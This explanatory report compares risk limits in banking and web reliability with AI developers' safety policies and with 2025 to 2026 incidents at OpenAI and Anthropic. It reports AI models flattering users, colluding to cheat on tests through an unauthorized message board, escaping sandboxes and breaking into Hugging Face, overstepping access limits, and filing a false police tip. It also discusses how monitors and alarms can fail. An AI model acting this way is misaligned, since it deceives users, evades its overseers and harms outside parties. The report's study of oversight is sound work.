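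The test is slow to separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. A correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more bad days in a year. If losses exceed a model's figure twice as often as they should, there is still about a 44% chance of four or fewer bad days, for which the bank faces no penalty. An error as large as JPMorgan's is easier to catch. If daily results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), halving a correct 99% figure raises the expected number of bad days from 2.5 to about 31 a year. Even then, it would take about 80 trading days to reach ten bad days, slightly longer than JPMorgan used its new model.

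Backtesting also depends on an honest record of each day's losses. JPMorgan had to reduce its reported revenue for the first quarter of 2012 by $660 million because the London traders had valued their positions too favorably, which hid losses on some days.

The Basel Committee's other answer was to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. It proposed the change on May 3, 2012, a week before JPMorgan announced its losses, and adopted it in 2016, using the worst 2.5% of days. Several countries have been slow to put it into force. Over the ten worst days in the earlier example, expected shortfall is $25 million for the first portfolio and $222.5 million for the second, so a limit on it would distinguish between them.

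Expected shortfall would not have corrected the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, because a formula that halves every movement also lowers the average loss. Expected shortfall also relies on the same 1,000 days of history. If the day that would have cost $2 billion came just before that period, the second portfolio would look about as safe as the first.

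## Anthropic's conditions for training and releasing models, 2023 to 2026

A company that sets its own limits can change them, and Anthropic has the longest record of doing so among AI developers. The company, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

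The policy deals with catastrophes that haven't happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make. Anthropic had no failures of this kind to count, so it made conditional promises instead. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause if they weren't ready.

### How the gate worked

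Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its 2023 models needed ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, which includes better protection against theft of the weights and filters on users' questions and the model's answers. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would be like. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

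To avoid crossing a threshold unnoticed, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or after three months of other improvements. The tests were meant to flag any model whose effective compute was within a factor of six of the threshold, so a model that barely passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold.

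In practice, nobody could measure the distance that well. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

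The 2023 policy had the same parts as an error budget, but they worked differently.

| | Google's error budget | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Failures that have already happened | What a model can do in tests |
| Who sets the limit | Product managers, developers and reliability engineers | Anthropic's management and board |
| What happens at the limit | Releases stop | The company adds safeguards, or pauses until it can |
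| What ends the restriction | Old failures drop out of the period | The safeguards meet the standard |
| Who can make an exception | Senior managers | The board, by changing the policy |

An exhausted error budget recovers as time passes, but a model that crosses a capability threshold stays over it, because a model that can help someone make a weapon today will still be able to next month. A capability threshold can also block training or release before anyone gets hurt, whereas an error budget restricts releases only after failures have occurred. However, engineers can count failed requests automatically, while somebody has to judge whether a model "substantially" helps a would-be terrorist.

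Anthropic hoped to create the same incentive as an error budget, by making safeguards as urgent as any other launch requirement.

### The threshold nobody could rule out

The October 2024 version of the policy made Anthropic responsible for showing that a model was still well short of each threshold. By May 2025 it could no longer show this for biological weapons, because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Those results didn't establish that the risk was high, but Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting to find out whether it was.

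Nine months later, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) still didn't know. It described the results of further research as ambiguous, even though it had supported an extensive laboratory trial. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

This decision is the best evidence that the policy worked. An error budget couldn't have led to it, because nothing had gone wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work of rewriting the policy, believes Anthropic's filters would be weaker without it. Good filters needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave those departments a common requirement. He is less sure that the result was worth so much effort.

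Anthropic was also able to meet the requirement, which it had loosened slightly on May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with the new safeguards. The revised security standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic was badly placed to decide that part of the standard was unnecessary, because the standard was about to bind the company.

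Anthropic had changed other requirements before they took effect. In 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching this "checkpoint" now called for more tests, because Anthropic had decided that the original level of ability wasn't dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

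Anthropic was less cautious about AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, but acknowledged that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Similar doubt about biological weapons had been enough to trigger the safeguards, but this time Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

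### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations for every developer on its own.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
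| Help expert teams make new weapons that could be far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise governments | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models won't do so |
| Automate or greatly speed up research | Do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and assess the models' behavior | Make a strong argument that even governments and the company's own chief executive couldn't misuse the models |

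Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place but weakened its promises about future models, especially on security. It previously implied that it would protect the most capable models from theft by governments before going further, but now only recommends doing so.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but the company promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty program. The roadmap resembles the oil industry's leading indicators, and missing a goal doesn't stop anything either.

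Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. This rule is useful because that argument is the easiest excuse for going ahead, and requiring more approval makes it a little harder to use.

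The report needs review by an outside organization only if it covers a model past the threshold for automating research and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. It publishes its findings but can't delay a model.

An appendix contains the conditional promises closest to the old pause. If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. It will also try to match a better safeguard that costs no more, though not necessarily by delaying.

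The appendix doesn't require a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic expects to be in roughly that situation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead.

### When a competitor goes first

Anthropic's policy had always allowed it to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. The 2023 version allowed this in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic might loosen them if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to act.

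OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

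These conditions are better than an unannounced change, but they let companies lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. Suppose the safeguards at two companies would stop 99% of attempts at serious misuse, and a third company releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. The first two could each lower theirs to 30% and still be more protective. OpenAI's test of overall risk should prevent this if the company applies it strictly. However, a company can easily argue that one more weakly protected model makes little difference when criminals already have another, and every company after the first can make the same argument.

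Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic hasn't had to wait for a competitor to proceed without stronger safety measures before doing so itself. Those measures apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or they are careful too.

### Defining a dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The changes since 2025 show how hard it is to set a limit in advance when nobody knows what the danger will look like.

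| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | At one level, fully automating entry-level research work; at a higher one, dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that the models' overall abilities must improve twice as fast, not just that researchers become twice as productive |
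| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of progress that probably comes from automation and seems likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years' progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that rate would mean improving by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

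Under the July version, models cross the threshold only if progress is also twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over a long period without such help. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its former speed, and AI doubles it, then AI is responsible for half of all progress. But the overall speed is the same as before, so the models haven't crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason for this condition is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't show. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but AI could take over much of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

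Four months later, in early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, and said it might rewrite the policy. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the next day Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

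Anthropic counted expected progress as well as observed progress, as a proactive limit should, but it may still have been late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data. The public is less able to check METR's reasoning, because its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence it found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers.

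A dramatic acceleration would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause under the earlier versions. Under the current version, it calls for work on the roadmap, may require an outside review, and triggers the promises about competitors.

### Slowing down without a rule

Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but said it had to go more slowly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

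He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. If each generation takes six months, the wait adds about 8% to the time. If AI cut development time to four weeks, the wait would add 50%, and however fast research became, there could be no more than 26 generations a year. A fixed wait therefore matters more as progress speeds up, which is useful in a speed limit, although 26 generations a year would still be extremely fast.

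The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He imagines six more generations once self-improvement takes off, with waits totaling 12 weeks. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

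The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a binding rule. It had clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it is equally free to resume.

### Was it ever a limit?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that the world's safety depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It made the same argument in June 2026, when it called for several leading companies to have the option of pausing together in a way others could verify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic's view is that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

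Karnofsky also argues that the old thresholds distorted people's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed safeguards that it had no realistic way to build in time, so the people assessing the model had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. He says the higher requirements also did little to motivate staff. They had worked urgently toward ASL-3 because they could reach it, whereas ASL-4 seemed to require either a long shot or a pause of perhaps several years. Google makes a similar case against a reliability target of 100%.

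The distortion is probably real, since JPMorgan's staff faced the same temptation. But a company can keep the consequences and still get a more honest assessment if someone else decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Nuclear plants, similarly, need the regulator's permission to use a new way of calculating risk. Version 3.0 goes partway by bringing in outside reviewers, but gives them no control over the consequences.

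Critics focus more on whether Anthropic's promise could be relied on than on whether changing it was wise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) argues that the company broke commitments that people had relied on when deciding whether to support it or work there. He quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had earlier told a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear." Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. On this view, the policy never really limited the company, because the company could remove any limit that competition made hard to keep, and its new promises deserve no more trust.

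This goes slightly too far, because the policy did change what Anthropic did in May 2025. Complying then took a lot of work but didn't require the company to fall behind. Anthropic removed the promise before a case arose in which complying would have meant falling behind. The critics' point holds for such cases, which are the ones in which a pause would matter most.

Habryka nevertheless agrees that the old policy was unworkable, and Mowshowitz thinks it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay is arguably costly, given how close the companies are, but it is hard to call extended.

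Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise that would tempt the company to play down risks. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that the company uses only internally. But they expect that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they think a report will never alarm the public as a pause would have. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

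Anthropic could adopt some of Williams and Freund's suggestions with little sacrifice, even if competitors did nothing. For example, it could commit to a minimum number of safety staff, or require the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. They also point out that a company that says only collective action can work should push harder for regulation.

### Limits from outside

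A US executive order from early June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most capable models, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Under the order, developers could give the government confidential access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.

The arrangement was voluntary, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company couldn't restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

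This is stop authority, not a budget or a published gate. It avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's policy, because the company couldn't excuse itself by deciding that compliance was too burdensome. But developers can't prepare for a limit they don't know, and the public can't tell whether officials are applying it fairly. An order against one company also leaves its competitors free to continue, which is the problem that led Anthropic to drop its own pause.

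State laws, by contrast, set out their requirements in advance but leave the most important limits to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

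New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises, but this is of limited use if the promises are weak.

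Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so the state laws don't bring back the pause. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for much more, including mandatory testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If such limits applied to every leading developer, Anthropic would lose its main reason for refusing to bind itself.

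## Launch decisions and emergency stops at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Thresholds like Anthropic's concern what a model could do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to stop releases, tests and training because of what their models had already done, much as a web company stops releases after too many errors. In most of these cases, no set limit determined when to stop, and people made the decision after discovering a problem.

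### The update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, with a new version that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had checked the update by scoring the model on standard sets of questions, having experts talk to it, testing its safety, and trying it on a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for problems like deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

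The scores were generally good, and users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched it despite their concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a kind of canary release, but it was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had just started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to flatter users for approval will do well on that measure. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, because it checked each file against the definition that contained the mistake.

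OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick for a fault that had triggered no alarm, and it was possible because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. But restoring the old model doesn't undo anything users did on the new one's advice.

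### Can a bad feeling block a launch?

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The blogger Willison (2025) found it thin, but compared the longer explanation that followed to a good outage postmortem. Under a new rule in the longer explanation, OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them well and the user trials looked good.

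This is a release gate that depends on judgment. It would have covered the testers' unease in April 2025, which a purely numerical gate would have missed. But OpenAI didn't say how much unease is enough to block a launch or who decides, so a manager who wants to launch can still conclude that the testers' concerns are minor.

There is some evidence that OpenAI has since held back a model because of its behavior. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox (an isolated computer for running tests) and posted to the software site GitHub. But that was an obvious security breach, and OpenAI would probably have paused the model even without the new rule. A better test of the rule would be another model that users love and a few experts distrust. Outsiders might never hear about such a case,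 since a company has little reason to announce a launch it dropped.

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy fairly easily before the launch. Suppose graders read 1,000 randomly chosen answers from each version and found 20 sycophantic ones from the old version and 60 from the new one. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. If OpenAI's objective allowed 3% of answers to be sycophantic, the new version's 6% would be a burn rate of 2. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the rollback.

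### Seven weeks of warnings

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI happened during a test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do, and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. The models escaped the sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test was scored. They obtained some private data there, but OpenAI's customers weren't affected. The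 model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table follows the account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident weren't aware of the board |
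| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents took down a shared internal service | Opened a security incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it found, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | Testing continued |
| July 11–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | Had not yet connected this with its own test |
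| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Began stopping the test, and made the connection the next day |

The July 4 outage was an ordinary reliability failure, which an error budget counts. If the service had a 99.9% objective over four weeks, an outage of about eight minutes would have used 20% of the budget, and Thurgood's example policy would have required the team to write a postmortem. Somebody might then have asked why the agents were sending so much traffic. A release freeze on the service wouldn't have helped, because it would have stopped engineers' changes but not the agents' activity.

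OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehavior. But OpenAI used it mostly for the work it considered riskiest, which didn't include this test. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring."

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior, so it is much less certain that the monitors would catch a different kind. METR and Redwood didn't check, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and planned remedies.

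### Thirty minutes to rule out a real alarm

After the incident, OpenAI stopped much more than the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate pause on running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI also deactivated the research model. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release.

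OpenAI slowed down partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A limit set beforehand therefore played some part in the slowdown, though it was a limit on ability rather than on the number of incidents.

On August 26 OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wanted to try smaller runs first and collect more evidence that its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. OpenAI published this condition for resuming but didn't say how much evidence would be enough. By contrast, anyone with access to the figures can check whether a web service is back within its target.

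OpenAI's new rule for alarms is much more definite. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying behavior. For the most severe alerts, the people who receive them are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents took about four hours to develop a general way of cheating on the test, so a pause within an hour might well have interrupted them. The rule also calls for a pause when people are unsure whether the alarm is real. The team that noticed the message board in May had no such rule, and testing went on. OpenAI is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

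The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the extra computing. If the monitors checked 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raised the most severe alarm for one in 10,000, staff would get ten false alarms a day. If a real breach happened once a month, there would be about 300 false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, staff would probably be quick to dismiss alarms as false.

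Anthropic has had this problem in a slower kind of review. Its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Anthropic's freeze before the accidents

The closest match to a release freeze at either company came in April 2026, three months before the break-in. During reinforcement learning, models practice on many artificial tasks, called environments. A model may learn to get the reward by cheating if an environment is flawed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalized a model's chain of thought, which might teach it to hide its real reasoning.

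Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and put each one back only after it had been fixed and had passed a new review. Google's freezes let unreleased changes pile up, but Anthropic asked the people who had built the environments to spend the freeze repairing them.

The freeze had a clear condition for ending, but people chose when it started. Anthropic could have set an automatic trigger, such as accepting no new environments once the review backlog exceeded ten days' work. If monitors flagged 50 environments a day and reviewers could clear 40, the backlog would grow by ten a day and reach that limit, 400 environments, in 40 days.

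Anthropic then ran an experiment that bears on whether small failures can warn of large ones. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let models cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much.

This is better evidence than most industries have for a link between minor and serious failures, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the result. If cheating in training leads to attacks, limiting cheating would also reduce the risk of attacks. However, the attacks were simulated, and a model trained only on flawed environments is an extreme case. Anthropic also says cheating isn't the only cause of such behavior.

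The freeze didn't cover tests, especially those run by outside partners. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A partner had mistakenly left the internet connection open, though the models had been told there was none. Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own. In August it said it didn't need to slow down as OpenAI had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But later that month it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

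| What stopped | What led to it | What came before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring after launch | OpenAI went back to the old version and began work on fixes |
| Changes to Anthropic's training environments, April 2026 | More flawed environments than staff could fix | A new review of every repaired environment |
| Some of OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | The break-in, and Astra's possible hacking ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
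| Anthropic's tests of hacking skills, summer 2026 | Unauthorized access to real systems | Stronger isolation and, for its own tests, software that blocks escape attempts |

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

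Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, or ran commands on someone else's server. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered the behavior much less serious than the summer's break-ins.

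Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Like a release freeze, this stops harmless work along with dangerous work. It also removes the hazard state completely, because a model without live web access can't send a false tip through a police website.

Under the ban, Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on real websites before customers use them there. Keeping the ban forever would move some of the risk from its tests to its customers. In August it had set a sensible condition for outside partners whose tests need the internet: Anthropic works with them to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its assigned task. The same condition would suit Anthropic's own tests.

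The 81-day delay was long for a company that keeps transcripts of its tests, but until the summer Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them, after the tests had finished. A review of one transcript in 100 would have a 99% chance of missing any single false tip. State deadlines for reporting incidents wouldn't have helped much either, because they apply to serious incidents and start only when somebody knows about one.

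### What the companies could have counted

An error budget would have worked badly for the break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search of its records for more cases like those it reported in July. Even an objective of 99.9999% clean transcripts would allow 481 bad ones among the 481 million. If Anthropic had found 48 attacks on real companies, it would have used only a tenth of that budget.

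The limit for unauthorized access to outside systems should be one event, harmful or not. Any confirmed case would stop that kind of test until somebody understood the cause. Under this rule, what the OpenAI team saw in late May would have stopped the work about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Error budgets would suit the more frequent problems that came first. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common as training went on. It could have set a limit on the rate of these attempts. OpenAI now plans to use severity thresholds during training to decide whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one.

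Another useful count is the number of tasks that may be impossible. In the July test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a task is solvable before they give it to a model. This check resembles the oil industry's leading indicators.

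These measures work only if people who see a problem report it to someone who can act. The OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in May needed to know that unauthorized internet access counted as an incident even if it did no damage, and needed a quick way to reach the people who could stop the run. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results.

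A budget could also discourage reporting, as fear of the consequences did at Texas City, because reporting an incident may delay a researcher's own project. An AI company could reduce this problem by counting an incident twice if the monitors or another team find it first, so that researchers would lose more by not reporting it.

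## Numerical risk budgets for catastrophic AI harm

A company can stop its tests and find the cause after a break-in, but it may not be able to after a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control over AI. Several researchers therefore want AI developers to set a numerical limit on the probability of such harm, as nuclear plants do for meltdowns and launch companies do for casualties.

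### Letting risk inform and capability govern

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI developer could similarly decide that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than some small amount.

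Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds with two limits that are easier to check. The first is the amount of computing power used in training. Anyone with the records can measure it, but it is a poor indicator of danger, and they would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. The second is a capability threshold, which is a better indicator. But a model that could help a terrorist is less dangerous if few terrorists can get access to it or if society has good defenses, and only a risk threshold takes these factors into account.

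They nevertheless recommend that capability thresholds govern most decisions and that risk thresholds only inform them. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that risk, and set its capability threshold accordingly. Before releasing a model, it would compare the model's test results with the capability threshold, and it could also estimate the risk directly. If the estimate were too high, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the estimate alone wouldn't determine whether it could release the model.

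Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

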